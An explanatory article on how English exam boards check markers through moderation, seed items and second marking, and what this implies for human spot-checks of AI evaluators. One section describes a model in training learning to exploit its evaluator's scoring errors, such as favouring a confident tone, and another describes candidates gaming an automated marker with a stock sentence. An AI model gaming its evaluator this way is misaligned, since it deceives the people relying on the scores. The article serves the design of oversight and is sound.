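# Human spot-checks of AI evaluators: what examination moderation teaches

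## How examination marking is checked, and what an AI evaluator does

Examination boards in England, formally called awarding bodies or awarding organisations, set public examinations, recruit people to mark them and issue the grades. They must follow the rules of a regulator, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual). There are about 240 boards, and they issue about 11 million certificates a year (Ofqual, 2024). The best-known qualifications are the GCSE, which pupils take at about 16, and the A level, which they take at about 18 and on which universities largely base their offers.

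An examination board needs thousands of markers because its most trusted examiner cannot mark everything, and two competent markers will often disagree about the same essay. The board therefore compares a small sample of each marker's work with marks it trusts more. It then decides whether the differences are tolerable and what to do with the rest of that marker's work. AI systems now judge school essays and the output of other AI systems, and the people responsible for them face the same problem of drawing a sound conclusion about many decisions from a few.

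### Coursework: the teacher marks and the board moderates

Boards run two checking regimes, and the difference between them starts with who gives the first mark. For coursework, which Ofqual calls non-exam assessment, it is often the candidate's own teacher. (A visiting examiner may mark it instead, or the school may send it straight to the board, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).)

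A candidate spends several weeks writing an A level history essay, marked out of 40, and hands it in at a centre, the exam boards' word for a school or college that enters candidates. The teacher reads it against the mark scheme, the written rules by which an answer earns marks, and gives it 31. Three colleagues mark other classes' essays. Every teacher in a centre has to mark to the same standard, so the four read some of the same essays and settle their differences before the centre submits any marks. Standardisation means bringing markers to a common standard before their marks count.

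The centre now reports a mark for each of its 60 candidates and sends the board the essays it asks for, say ten. A moderator, an experienced marker paid by the board, re-marks the ten. Suppose the moderator's marks are about three lower than the teachers'. The board ignores differences within a set tolerance, but three marks exceeds it here, so the board lowers the marks of all 60 candidates. The history essay goes from 31 to 28. If the differences had been small, the 31 would have stood. In either case, it is quite possible that nobody at the board read that essay.

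Moderation means re-marking a sample of a centre's marked work to decide whether all its marks should stand or change. Suppose an outside moderator re-marks ten essays from a centre with 60 candidates and finds the teachers' marks three too high. In the simplest version, all 60 candidates lose three marks, including the 50 whose essays the moderator did not read. In practice, boards use a finer rule to work out the change from the sample. The justification is that the same few teachers marked all 60 essays, and a teacher who was generous to ten pupils was probably generous to the others.

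In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, the chief regulator Sir Ian Bauckham told exam boards that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether extended writing done without supervision is entirely the student's own. Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications. Moderation does not help establish who wrote an essay, because a moderator who agrees with the teacher's mark is agreeing only about the essay's quality.

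### Examination answers: the board marks and watches its markers

For written examinations, the board's own examiners give the first mark, and they work in a hierarchy. Each paper has a principal examiner, who sets the standard of marking and is usually in charge of the questions and the mark scheme. Below the principal examiner, team leaders each supervise a group of assistant examiners, who do most of the marking. Titles vary between boards, and Ofqual writes only of "senior examiners". Most examiners are current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching and ten years' examining experience.

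This example follows a single answer to a history question worth 15 marks. Before live marking starts, the senior examiners choose some real answers and agree what mark each deserves. Boards call this the definitive mark; the general term is reference mark, the mark used to judge a marker. Assistant examiners train on the mark scheme and must then mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before the board lets them begin. This is standardisation again, but here the senior examiners set the standard, whereas the four history teachers had to agree on one among themselves.

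The board scans the candidate's script, and the marking software sends the answers to examiners. On many papers, one candidate's answers go to several examiners. An assistant examiner sees the 15-mark answer on a screen, with no name or school attached, and gives it 9. Usually, no second person reads the answer. The 9 goes into the candidate's total, and the board turns totals into grades.

Most boards that mark on screen monitor examiners with seed items, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. The software adds them unannounced to the examiner's queue. Suppose an assistant examiner who gave a history answer 9 marks gives 6 to a seed whose definitive mark is 11. The board may pause or stop the examiner, retrain them and check them before they carry on. It may also review what they have already marked. If it does, a second examiner reads the history answer, and the 9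 may change because of a mistake the first examiner made on another candidate's work. Where examiners still mark on paper, they send samples of their marked scripts to a more senior examiner. If the samples fall short of the standard, the board may stop the examiner and give the scripts to someone else.

The two systems therefore correct marking in different ways. A board cannot easily replace a school's history teachers, so it adjusts the marks they gave. It can replace an examiner, and prefers to have someone mark the answers again. Someone who runs an AI marker can use either remedy, but the two require very different amounts of resources.

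Second marking and reviews of marking are easy to confuse with moderation. In second marking, another marker marks the same work, with or without seeing the first mark. Moderators do this for a sample, and a university department might do it for every dissertation. A review of marking happens after the results are out, when a centre, usually on behalf of a disappointed candidate, asks the board to look again at how an examiner marked a particular script. The person who thinks the mark is wrong chooses the script, so the scripts reviewed are very different from those a board would select itself.

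### Random, systematic and targeted error

A marker's error on an answer is the mark they gave minus the reference mark. The way these errors arise strongly affects what a check can find.

Random error has no pattern. An examiner marks five answers, all with a reference mark of 12, and gives them 14, 11, 12, 10 and 13. The errors are +2, −1, 0, −2 and +1, which add up to zero although their average size is 1.2 marks. Much of this error cancels out over a whole paper. If a candidate writes 20 answers and each is marked with an independent error with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one mark, the error in the total has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 marks.

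Systematic error has a pattern, so it accumulates. If each of the 20 answers gets one mark too many, the total is 20 marks too high. Constant generosity like this is at least easy to spot. Suppose an examiner marks conventional answers exactly but takes three marks off any answer that argues in an unusual order, as one answer in ten does. The examiner's average error is only −0.3 marks, which looks harmless, but candidates lose three marks on every unconventional answer.

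Targeted error is error that someone deliberately causes in order to gain from it. For example, an automated marker might add six marks to any essay containing a certain stock sentence, and five candidates out of a thousand might discover this and use the sentence. The average error across the thousand essays would be only 0.03 marks, and a checker who drew 20 essays at random would miss all five about nine times in ten. The five may also tell their friends, so five hundred candidates might use the sentence the next year. Boards already face a similar problem in coursework, where a teacher under pressure for results may mark generously on purpose, but that generosity tends to affect all of the centre's marks, so a sample of ten will usually show it.

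### AI evaluators: marking, testing and training

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores work, ranks it, or decides whether it passes. One use is marking what candidates write. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, sorts the available systems into four types. In the oldest, designers choose which features of an answer to measure, and the system learns from human-marked answers how to combine them into a mark. The second type is a deep neural network that learns from marked answers without anyone choosing the features. The other two use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In one, developers train the model further on marked answers. In the other, they only give it instructions, such as the mark scheme, and ask for a mark.

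An expert checking the marks can fully reconstruct how the system reached them only with the oldest type. The first two types give the same answer the same mark every time, but a language model may not. Its mark for a single essay can therefore contain random error, as a tired examiner's can, as well as any systematic error. Williamson also points out that an AI system need not be the first marker. It can instead check human examiners' marks or pick out unusual answers for a person to read.

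A second use is testing AI models. Developers and outside testers put hundreds or thousands of questions to a model and must grade each answer. If the right answer is a number, a simple program can check it. If the answer is an essay, a piece of advice or the record of a long task, testers commonly give it to another model along with written criteria, which serve as a mark scheme. People see only the pass rate, which grading errors can distort. If a model answers 700 out of 1,000 questions acceptably, and the grader passes all of those plus 40 bad answers, the published pass rate will be 74%, and the model will look better than a rival whose true pass rate is 72%.

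In the third use, the evaluator supplies the score from which a model learns. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores each one, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times, so errors in the scoring grow. If the evaluator gives an extra mark for a confident tone, training pushes the model towards a confident tone, and the evaluator is wrong about a growing share of answers. The result looks more like the stock-sentence essays than an examiner's bad day, although no one has set out to cheat. Unlike an examination, training also has no disappointed candidate who might ask for a review.

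### Why people check only a sample

People check only a sample because checking everything would take too long. If a careful reader needs three minutes per answer, re-marking a test of 10,000 answers takes 500 hours. Re-marking a training run with a million scored answers takes 50,000 hours, or close to 28 years of one person's full-time work. Williamson describes the same problem in examinations. If an AI system were the main marker, people could second-mark all the answers, second-mark some of them, or only monitor the statistics, but it is hard to add human review without losing the savings that made the AI attractive.

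A sample is informative only if the decisions people read resemble the ones they don't. This is easier to achieve with an AI evaluator in one respect, because it may be one model with one set of instructions, while a board with 500 examiners has 500 sets of habits to learn about. But a single fault in that model can affect every mark of the affected kind, because no other examiners with different habits are marking some of the work.

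Some operators use the AI's own confidence, rather than random sampling, to choose which answers a person checks. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses, and answers on which the system had lower confidence went to a person. The association represents the digital assessment industry and chose to describe a success. Agreement of 91% leaves up to 900 disagreements in every 10,000 answers, and the scheme works only to the extent that the system passes those answers to people. Williamson cautions that the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect how accurate they are, so someone also has to check a few of the marks given with high confidence.

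### Ofqual's rule on AI as the sole marker

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, wrote to all awarding bodies in September 2023 to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations. It gave two reasons the following April. Marking decisions require human judgement, and Ofqual wanted to be cautious because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the marks unfair.

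With better technology, good enough evidence could settle the worry about accuracy, but it would not affect the first reason, because Ofqual's definition requires an assessor to be a person, whether they are marking work or reviewing someone else's marks. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, gives this definition and adds that the rule also covers work that centres mark. Using a flawless AI as the sole marker would still break the rule, and so would a teacher who pasted coursework into a chatbot and copied out the marks.

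Ofqual repeated its ban on AI as sole marker in January 2026. *Using AI in marking* (Ofqual, 2026) describes AI as promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy with one that has more on efficiency and growth. Ofqual's notice, reposted by the teachers' association BATOD as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, describes the regulatory approach as unchanged, so the ban appears to stand.

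The main question for spot-checks is how much human involvement is enough, and it remains unsettled. Suppose an AI system marks every script and people re-mark one in twenty. People are involved in the process as a whole, but for 19 candidates in 20 the AI is the sole marker. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement that accountability needs "a key regulatory question" and does not answer it, though at one point the working paper treats the use of AI as a "sole or primary marker" as non-compliant. On that wording, the one-in-twenty scheme is non-compliant however well people draw the sample.

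Parts of the United States adopted machine scoring some time ago. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for school districts, reported in 2026 that machines alone had scored about 90% of the essays in New Jersey's state tests the year before, citing a spokesman for the state's education department. For the new tests of spring 2026, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, expected to send about a quarter of responses to human scorers and leave the rest to its scoring engine.

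The newsletter also describes a failure in Massachusetts in 2025, when an AI system run by the contractor Cognia mis-scored roughly 1,400 essays in the state tests. A third-grade teacher in the city of Lowell noticed the problem before the state or Cognia did. An assistant superintendent in Lowell reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found, among other things, that the system had taken points off pupils who quoted the passage without using quotation marks. This was a partial systematic error, since it affected only one kind of answer.

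## Fixing the reference mark against which the AI is judged

The assistant superintendent who reviewed nearly 1,000 essays in Lowell needed some idea of the right score to call one wrong. Almost any sensible reader's idea would be enough to catch a fault as crude as docking points for missing quotation marks, but most disagreements about marks are harder to settle. If an AI marker gives a history essay 11 out of 15 and a teacher gives it 8, someone has to decide what the essay deserves before anyone can say which marker was wrong, if either was.

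### The senior examiner's mark

England's exam boards use seniority to decide which mark is correct. QCA, the agency that regulated exams before Ofqual, treated the correct mark as the one the most senior marker would give. This is practical because a board needs reference marks before live marking starts, when only the senior examiners have marked anything, and it needs someone who can end an argument about a difficult script.

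Senior examiners set a definitive mark for each seed. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), one senior examiner may decide the mark or several may agree it, usually with the principal examiner among them, and boards keep no formal record of who took part. The data therefore don't show whether a mark was debated by several examiners or decided by one.

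Exam boards do not always defer to the senior examiner. For long answers, some also have two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the second examiner is always senior and their mark stands. In another, the candidate gets the higher mark, whichever examiner gave it, unless the two marks are too far apart. For example, a candidate given marks of 9 and 11 gets 11.

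### The examiners' consensus

The rival view is that the right mark is the one a community of competent examiners would agree on. *Fostering communities of practice in examining*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, draws on a social theory of learning to argue that complex work should be judged within such a community. On this view, the principal examiner is a well-informed member of the group but does not define the right mark. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013), in *A review of literature on marking reliability research*, point out that combining several people's marks means accepting that examiners can legitimately differ, which conflicts with treating the most senior examiner's mark as the truest.

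In *What makes marking reliable?*, Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2010) could find no earlier experiment verifying the claim that a community of practice makes marking reliable.

The choice of reference can change which markers look accurate. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, studied 22 A level papers that the board AQA marked in 2003. Each examiner had to pass a check on ten scripts. Five were photocopies that everyone on the paper marked, with the principal examiner's marks as the reference. The other five came from the examiner's own pile, and the reference was the mark given by the team leader, who could see the examiner's mark. Across 567 examiners, the two measures of accuracy within teams correlated only moderately, at 0.60 (1 would be perfect agreement).

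The photocopies also showed that how far an examiner's marks were from the principal examiner's depended more on the team than on the individual. Teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in accuracy, and individuals within teams for 6%. All the teams on a paper had trained with the same example scripts and the same official marks, but at different tables. This is awkward for the consensus view, since five examiners who agree may simply have had the same team leader.

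### One senior examiner against many juniors

If the senior examiner and the assistant examiners disagree, a third measure is needed to choose between their marks. For seed scripts from OCR, the exam board that belongs to the University of Cambridge, the candidate's other exam results can serve as that measure. Each seed has a definitive mark and marks from many assistant examiners, and it comes from a real candidate who sat other exams that summer. On this test, the better reference mark is the one that better predicts those results.

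The data cover 10,786 scripts from 724 papers between 2015 and 2018, with at least five assistant examiners per script. The assistants' average mark correlated slightly better with candidates' other results than the definitive mark did (0.778 against 0.761), even though the average included marks from people whom the board later stopped for poor marking. The difference was very small in science and maths (0.793 against 0.788) and largest in the group of subjects that includes the humanities (0.771 against 0.744).

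When smaller groups of assistants were drawn at random, one assistant's mark predicted noticeably worse than the definitive mark, two assistants' marks together slightly worse, and three or more together better. So it takes between two and three assistants to match the principal examiner's mark. Adding the second assistant brings the largest gain. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) reports a similar pattern in an experiment Lucas ran with biology scripts in 1971, where adding a second examiner improved reliability more than adding a third or fourth.

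Other exam results are an indirect yardstick, though. An assistant examiner who rewards general cleverness or fluent prose may predict a candidate's other grades better than a principal examiner who rewards knowledge of history, and still be the worse history marker. The simpler explanation is that averaging removes individual quirks, which fits the pattern across subjects, because the gain is largest where examiners disagree most. But validating an AI marker only by how well it predicts other exam results would be unwise, because a language model that scored fluency and ignored the history could do very well.

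Even these two good references differ from each other. The difference is fairly predictable and can be estimated by squaring the maximum mark of each question, adding up the squares, taking the square root and dividing by 12. For an 80-mark paper with four 20-mark questions, this gives √(4 × 20²) ÷ 12, or 3.3 marks. For a paper with 80 one-mark questions, it gives 0.7 marks. An AI marker whose marks were much closer than this to the definitive marks would probably have learned the principal examiner's personal habits as well as the standard.

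### How often marks match the definitive mark

Ofqual has measured how far ordinary marks differ from definitive marks, and anyone checking an AI marker could use the same method. Rhead and colleagues collected about 11.8 million marks on seeds from four exam boards and subtracted the definitive mark from each. In physics, where most questions are worth six marks or fewer, about 95% of the 2015 marks matched the definitive mark exactly. Exact matches become rarer as questions get longer.

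Candidates care about grades, so the researchers converted these differences into the chance of getting the grade that the definitive marks would produce. They added up the average difference on each question and its variance (the standard deviation squared) over the paper, and assumed that the total error followed a bell curve. Suppose grades are ten marks wide and the total error averages zero, with a standard deviation of four marks. A candidate in the middle of a grade gets that grade about 79% of the time, and a candidate on a boundary about half the time. If grades were 20 marks wide, with the same marking, the candidate in the middle would get that grade 99% of the time.

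Two years later, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira published an update, also titled *Marking consistency metrics*, that applied the method to whole qualifications from summer 2017. The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a maths qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification. The probability of receiving the definitive grade was lower for single papers, because errors on different papers partly cancel out across a qualification. It averaged roughly 0.88 in maths, 0.8 in physics and 0.5 in history.

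All of this assumes that the seeds are reliable. If boards choose seeds that are easy to mark, the figures overstate how accurately examiners mark. Rhead and colleagues also had to assume that every definitive mark was right, though they accept that a definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners give a different one.

Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, made the same measurement on scripts not chosen for clarity. For each of 23 exam papers, up to eight examiners (normally the principal examiner, two team leaders and five assistants) marked the same 100 scripts. The table covers the exam papers common to both projects and gives the standard deviation of the difference from the reference mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

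| Subject | Seeds in live marking | Same 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Biology GCSE | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| English language GCSE | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| English literature GCSE | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Economics A level | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| English literature AS | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| History AS | 11.2 | 14.8 |

The AS is a qualification below the full A level. The spread on the 100 scripts was on average about a third larger than on the seeds. Seeds are less ambiguous than ordinary scripts, and examiners may have taken less care when no real grade was at stake. But the two methods agreed closely about which papers were hard to mark consistently.

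On OCR's AS history paper, the other examiners' marks averaged 11 percentage points above the principal examiner's. By that reference, the whole group was far too generous. Against the group's median mark, the average error almost disappears, and the principal examiner looks out of line. This marking took place about eight months after the live exams, and Holmes and colleagues could not rule out that some principal examiners' own standards had drifted. If that happened here, an AI marker trained on the summer's marks and checked against this examiner in February would have failed for applying the standard it was trained on.

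### Is one grade in four wrong?

Dennis Sherwood, a persistent critic of exam grading, turned the 2018 figures into a headline. In HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…*, a post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Sherwood treated the definitive grade as the right one and worked out that about a quarter of grades differ from it. Sherwood does not blame careless examiners. Marking is of high quality and outright mistakes are fairly rare, according to an earlier post, HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*

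After the Sunday Times covered the subject in August 2019, the regulator, Ofqual, replied in its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) that not every answer has a single right mark, especially in essay subjects, so two different grades could both be sound estimates of what a candidate can do. Sherwood asked in *Dear Ofqual…* (2019) why, in that case, the certificate shows only one grade.

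In *How reliable are exam grades?*, Curnock Cook calls the one-in-four claim erroneous, along with the milder claim that grades are reliable only to within one grade either way. But Ofqual's then chief regulator, Glenys Stacey, accepted the milder claim in front of MPs in September 2020, as Sherwood recounts in *School exams don't have to be fair*.

Sherwood and Ofqual use the same numbers but disagree about whether the definitive mark is the only correct one. If it is, Sherwood's arithmetic holds, but if it is one of several defensible marks, "wrong" is too strong a word, and a candidate's chance of getting a legitimate grade is higher than the published figure. Ofqual's defence also implies that a candidate's grade can depend on which examiner read the essay, and Sherwood is right that the certificate hides this.

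Anyone who wants a human benchmark for an AI marker still has to rely on exams from 2017, because newer figures of this kind do not seem to exist. Sherwood, in *Exam marking consistency*, complains that Ofqual has published grade reliability by subject just once, in November 2018. When an MP asked about the adequacy of marking, Ofqual (2025) pointed to its existing research and gave no new numbers. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* does give recent statistics on challenged marks, reporting that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 papers they looked at after summer 2025. But someone had a reason to challenge those papers, so they reveal little about ordinary marking.

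### What one checker's disagreement proves

Suppose human marks for an essay vary around the consensus with a standard deviation of 2. An AI marker gives the essay 12 and one checker gives it 9. Even if 12 is exactly the consensus, a checker's mark will differ from it by three or more about 13% of the time, so one such disagreement is weak evidence about the AI's accuracy.

If four checkers mark the essay independently, the standard deviation of their average is 2/√4, or 1. An average of 9 would then be three standard deviations from 12. If 12 were right, a gap that large would happen by chance only about once in 370 times, so it is good evidence against the 12. This check is also expensive, since halving the noise took four checkers instead of one, and halving it again would take sixteen.

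The calculation assumes that the checkers' errors are independent. If each checker's error, with a standard deviation of 2, instead combines an error that all the checkers share, with a standard deviation of 1, and a personal error with a standard deviation of √3 (the squares, 1 and 3, add up to 4), the average of four checkers has a standard deviation of √(1 + 3/4), about 1.3. Adding more checkers cannot bring it below 1. The team effects that Baird and colleagues found are such shared errors.

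Random errors in the reference mark matter less when the question is whether the AI is generous on average. Over 100 essays with one independent checker each, these errors shift the average difference between the AI's marks and the checkers' marks by only about 0.2 marks. A single checker per essay can therefore reveal a constant error of one mark, but can't show that the AI marked any particular essay wrongly.

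Noise in the checker's marks also makes good markers look mediocre. With these numbers, a perfect AI marker will differ from a single checker by 1.6 marks on average, and one as erratic as the humans will differ by about 2.3, which is not dramatically more. Two people can independently mark some of the same essays to tell these cases apart. The variance of the difference between their marks is twice the noise variance of one mark, so if it is 8, the noise variance is 4. Subtracting 4 from the variance of the AI–human differences leaves the variance due to the AI.

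The 91% agreement that the e-Assessment Association reported is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree on those questions. In the international studies of six-mark questions that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%.

### Essays, sums and work beyond the checker

Which reference is suitable depends on what the AI is for. Williamson notes that developers may want an AI marker to predict human marks, copy them (flaws included), complement them or improve on them. Definitive marks are a natural reference for an AI that is meant to imitate senior examiners. But they cannot show that an AI marks better than those examiners, because the check counts an error against the AI whenever it is right and the senior examiner is wrong.

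When experts legitimately differ, averaging their scores can produce a poor reference mark. Suppose testers ask six careers advisers to score a chatbot's advice to someone who is thinking of leaving a job. Three give it 4 out of 10 because it ignores money, and three give it 8 because it takes the person's unhappiness seriously. An AI evaluator that gave 6 would match the average exactly but agree with none of the advisers. It makes more sense to keep all six scores and to score the financial advice separately from the response to the person. Testers who instead accepted any score from 4 to 8 would miss a lot of real errors. If the evaluator's scores will be used to train a model, someone should decide openly which advisers the model ought to learn from, because averaging the scores hides that choice.

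When an answer can be checked, marking it depends little on opinion. A sum has a right answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. But the tests may be incomplete, and the answer key may contain mistakes. A program may pass 20 tests and fail on an input that nobody thought of, and a computer will consistently apply any mistake in the key. Ofqual's 2016 data included 54.5 million computer-marked answers with no discrepancy between first and final mark, which shows that the marking was consistent but not that every key was correct.

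Work that exceeds the checker's competence has no close parallel in school exams, since a principal examiner can be expected to know more history than the candidates. Suppose a model writes a 40-page mathematical argument with a subtle gap in it. The AI evaluator spots the gap and fails the argument, but four human checkers miss it and pass the argument. Because the checkers all agree, the reference mark looks excellent and the evaluator appears to have made a mistake. Averaging their marks doesn't correct an error they all make. Tisi and colleagues cite a similar warning from Newton, that measures of reliability take no account of systematic error.

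Sometimes a test can replace the checkers' opinion. Software can verify a proof written in a formal language, and a forecast can be checked against the event once it happens. Otherwise, the person running the check can break the work into steps small enough for people to follow. Giving the checkers some work with a known flaw and counting how many of them find it also helps. If only three in ten do, their approval of other work is very weak evidence that it is sound.

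### One judge, a panel or a test

An objective test is the best reference when the right answer does not depend on anyone's judgement. People then need to mark only what the test does not cover, such as whether a correct program is readable.

One senior judge makes sense when someone has to choose the standard. For example, someone at the company should decide how blunt its chatbot is, and polling ten experts would not find the answer. A single judge is also good enough for short, tightly specified questions, since extra markers add almost nothing on OCR's seeds for these. The same is true in the first days of a check, when no other marks exist.

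For long, open-ended work, three or more competent markers are a better reference than one very good one. They should mark separately before they discuss anything, because otherwise they may just repeat one marker's opinion. Ideally, they should not all have trained together. Keeping each mark, with a record of who gave it, is useful because the spread shows how seriously to take a disagreement with the AI.

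A senior judge and a panel can also work in sequence. The judge sets the first reference marks, and the panel's average replaces any that the panel consistently disputes. Exam boards currently ask the principal examiner to review a disputed definitive mark, but principal examiners can be unwilling to change it. The developer of an AI marker has the opposite temptation, to "correct" the reference whenever it differs from the AI's mark. A sensible rule is that only people who have not seen the AI's mark may change the reference.

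## Choosing which decisions a human checks

Three independent markers per essay give a good reference mark, but they are expensive. An operator who can check only 150 essays out of 10,000 has to choose them according to what the check is for. A sample that gives a fair estimate of how often the evaluator errs will usually contain few errors to correct. Picking essays the evaluator probably mismarked finds more errors, but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Exam boards use several compromises between the two approaches.

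### Coursework: a sample across the mark range

An exam board chooses which coursework to re-mark only after the centre has submitted its marks, so teachers cannot save their most careful marking for the pieces a moderator will read. *The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment* (Gill, 2015) describes the procedure at OCR. The sample includes the pieces with the centre's highest and lowest marks and some in between. The moderator re-marks a first batch and stops if every difference is within tolerance. If any difference is beyond tolerance, the moderator re-marks a second batch, and may take a third if the differences then follow no consistent pattern. The table gives the number of pieces as a running total.

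| Candidates at the centre | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–100 | 101–200 | Over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | All | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After the second stage | All | All | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| After the third stage | All | All | All | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026) keeps the same upper limits (all the work from centres with up to 15 candidates, and 15, 20 or 25 pieces from larger ones) and attributes them to rules that the boards share. Moderators still begin with a small part of the sample and read more if the marks look wrong, though the document does not give the sizes of the earlier stages. A centre with 60 history candidates sends in 15 essays, and if those sizes have not changed, the moderator may read only six.

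Starting with a small sample saves a lot of reading. In June 2012, moderators found no difference beyond tolerance at 72% of OCR's 35,011 moderated centres, so they could stop after the first batch at those centres.

Gill's worked example shows why the batch has to include work from both ends of the mark range. A centre marked 15 pieces, each out of 40, with a tolerance of two marks. The moderator was within one mark of the centre on the five pieces it had given between 21 and 31, but took up to four marks off the best pieces and added up to three to the weaker ones. The centre would have passed if the moderator had read only the five from the middle.

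Dynamic sampling applies the same idea with fewer checks. The International Baccalaureate, an organisation that runs school programmes and examinations in many countries, describes the method in *Assessment principles and practices* (2020). It asks a school for ten, eight, five or fewer pieces of work, depending on how many students take the subject. An examiner first marks three of them, spread across the range of marks. If the teacher's marks for those three are within tolerance, all the teacher's marks stand. Otherwise, the examiner marks the rest of the sample and the organisation works out an adjustment. The organisation also checks the examiners by giving them some pieces with known marks.

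The International Baccalaureate tends to leave work with full marks out of the sample, so that strong students can still move up after moderation. Yet it also says that teachers commonly give full marks to students who do not deserve them. Examiners therefore seldom check full marks directly, even though these marks are often wrong, and any correction has to be based on the trend in the pieces they do check.

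### Why a range sample suits a teacher better than an AI

Six essays can stand for 60 only if the teacher's errors change smoothly with the mark. OCR's data mostly bear this out. Even among centres whose marks the board adjusted, the correlation between the centre's marks and the moderator's was above 0.95 in almost 82% of cases. The teachers had the wrong standard but put the candidates in nearly the right order. (These correlations come from the sampled work only, and choosing work from both ends of the range pushes them up somewhat.)

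An AI marker's errors may be unrelated to an essay's mark. Suppose an AI has the Massachusetts fault over quotation marks, and it affects 3% of essays, both excellent and poor. A sample of 15 essays, even if spread evenly across the range of marks, will contain fewer than one affected essay on average.

Even if one does turn up, moderators following the usual procedure may dismiss it as an outlier. When the difference between the teacher's mark and the moderator's is extreme for one candidate compared with the trend, Cambridge OCR gives that candidate the moderator's mark and leaves the others' marks unaffected. This is fair to the teacher's other pupils. But when an AI marks 10,000 essays, an outlier may be the first sign of a fault that affects 300 of them.

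An operator can instead spread the sample over other features, such as the question, the answer's length or whether it quotes the passage. This helps with faults that somebody has thought of, but giving every answer some chance of selection is safer for the rest.

### Seeds and random second marking

Seeding tests examiners on chosen answers. Rhead and colleagues report that seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers in an examiner's queue. Some boards insert single questions and others insert whole scripts. In either case, the examiner's mark for the seed does not affect the candidate.

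Seeding suits a large team because senior examiners settle the mark for an answer once, and the board can then use it to test 500 assistant examiners. With a single AI model, the same effort gives only one observation. But running an AI on old seeds costs almost nothing, so an operator can keep a few hundred and repeat the whole set whenever the model or its instructions change. The set will still contain only the kinds of answer that senior examiners picked out beforehand. And if the developers trained the model on those answers, marking them accurately proves very little.

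In random second marking, which some boards use for long answers, boards pick both live answers and pairs of examiners at random, so the sample can include kinds of answer that nobody foresaw. The reference mark is weaker, however, because at some boards the second examiner may be another assistant examiner. Boards use this method far less than seeding. The data that Rhead and colleagues collected included about 600,000 answers of this type, or one for every 20 seeds. For an AI marker, the proportions should probably be closer to the reverse, since unforeseen answers are the greater worry and there is only one marker to test.

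### Targeted second marking

An exam board might get more out of second marking by targeting it. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) tested this, using "targeted" to refer to the choice of examiners rather than scripts. The exam board AQA carried out the study for the National Assessment Agency, using two papers with a record of unreliable marking, GCSE English and AS business studies. Each of the 67 examiners marked 100 scripts from one of the papers.

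Fearnley paired examiners, averaged each pair's marks, and measured how far the average was from a senior examiner's mark. Some pairs were random. For the targeted pairs, Fearnley used the examiners' records from the previous summer to match people of similar consistency, and where possible put a severe marker with a lenient one so that their errors would cancel.

On the English paper, which was out of 54, single examiners differed from the senior examiner by 3.9 marks on average, random pairs by 3.1 and targeted pairs by 3.3. In business studies, which was out of 55, the average differences were 5.2, 4.5 and 4.5. All these examiners worked from clean copies. In another group, where the pairs were targeted and the second examiner could see the first one's marks, pairing reduced the average difference by 0.4 marks in English and not at all in business studies.

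The random pairs did at least as well as the targeted ones, as Wood and Quinn had also found in 1976. One likely reason is that the records used for targeting were limited to 15 to 25 re-marked scripts per examiner and a senior examiner's rough rating of consistency. Fearnley doubted that second marking was worthwhile, since the largest gain was about a sixth of a grade and every script would need two examiners. Pairing two AI judges because their past errors seem to offset each other could also work no better than pairing judges at random, if the record of those errors is as limited.

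Checks can also target individual scripts. Before it releases results, the International Baccalaureate re-marks the work of candidates whose grades seem too low compared with their predicted grades. This is an efficient way to find errors that hurt candidates, but it is not designed to find grades that are too high. Fearnley also mentions a 2004 proposal by Lamprianou in which a person and a computer program would both mark every script, and a second person would settle their disagreements.

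### Sending low-confidence answers to people

Texas uses a signal that takes less work to produce, a confidence value that the scoring engine attaches to each of its own scores. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers for its STAAR tests in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 with the new system. Cambium Assessment, which also scores New Jersey's tests, supplies the engine.

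Cambium produced the confidence values by fitting a statistical model to answers that people had marked. The model uses patterns in the engine's output to predict whether the engine's score will match the human one. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence go to a human scorer, who does not see the engine's score and whose own score counts. The system also sends people a random tenth of answers and answers with odd features, such as many words absent from the training sample.

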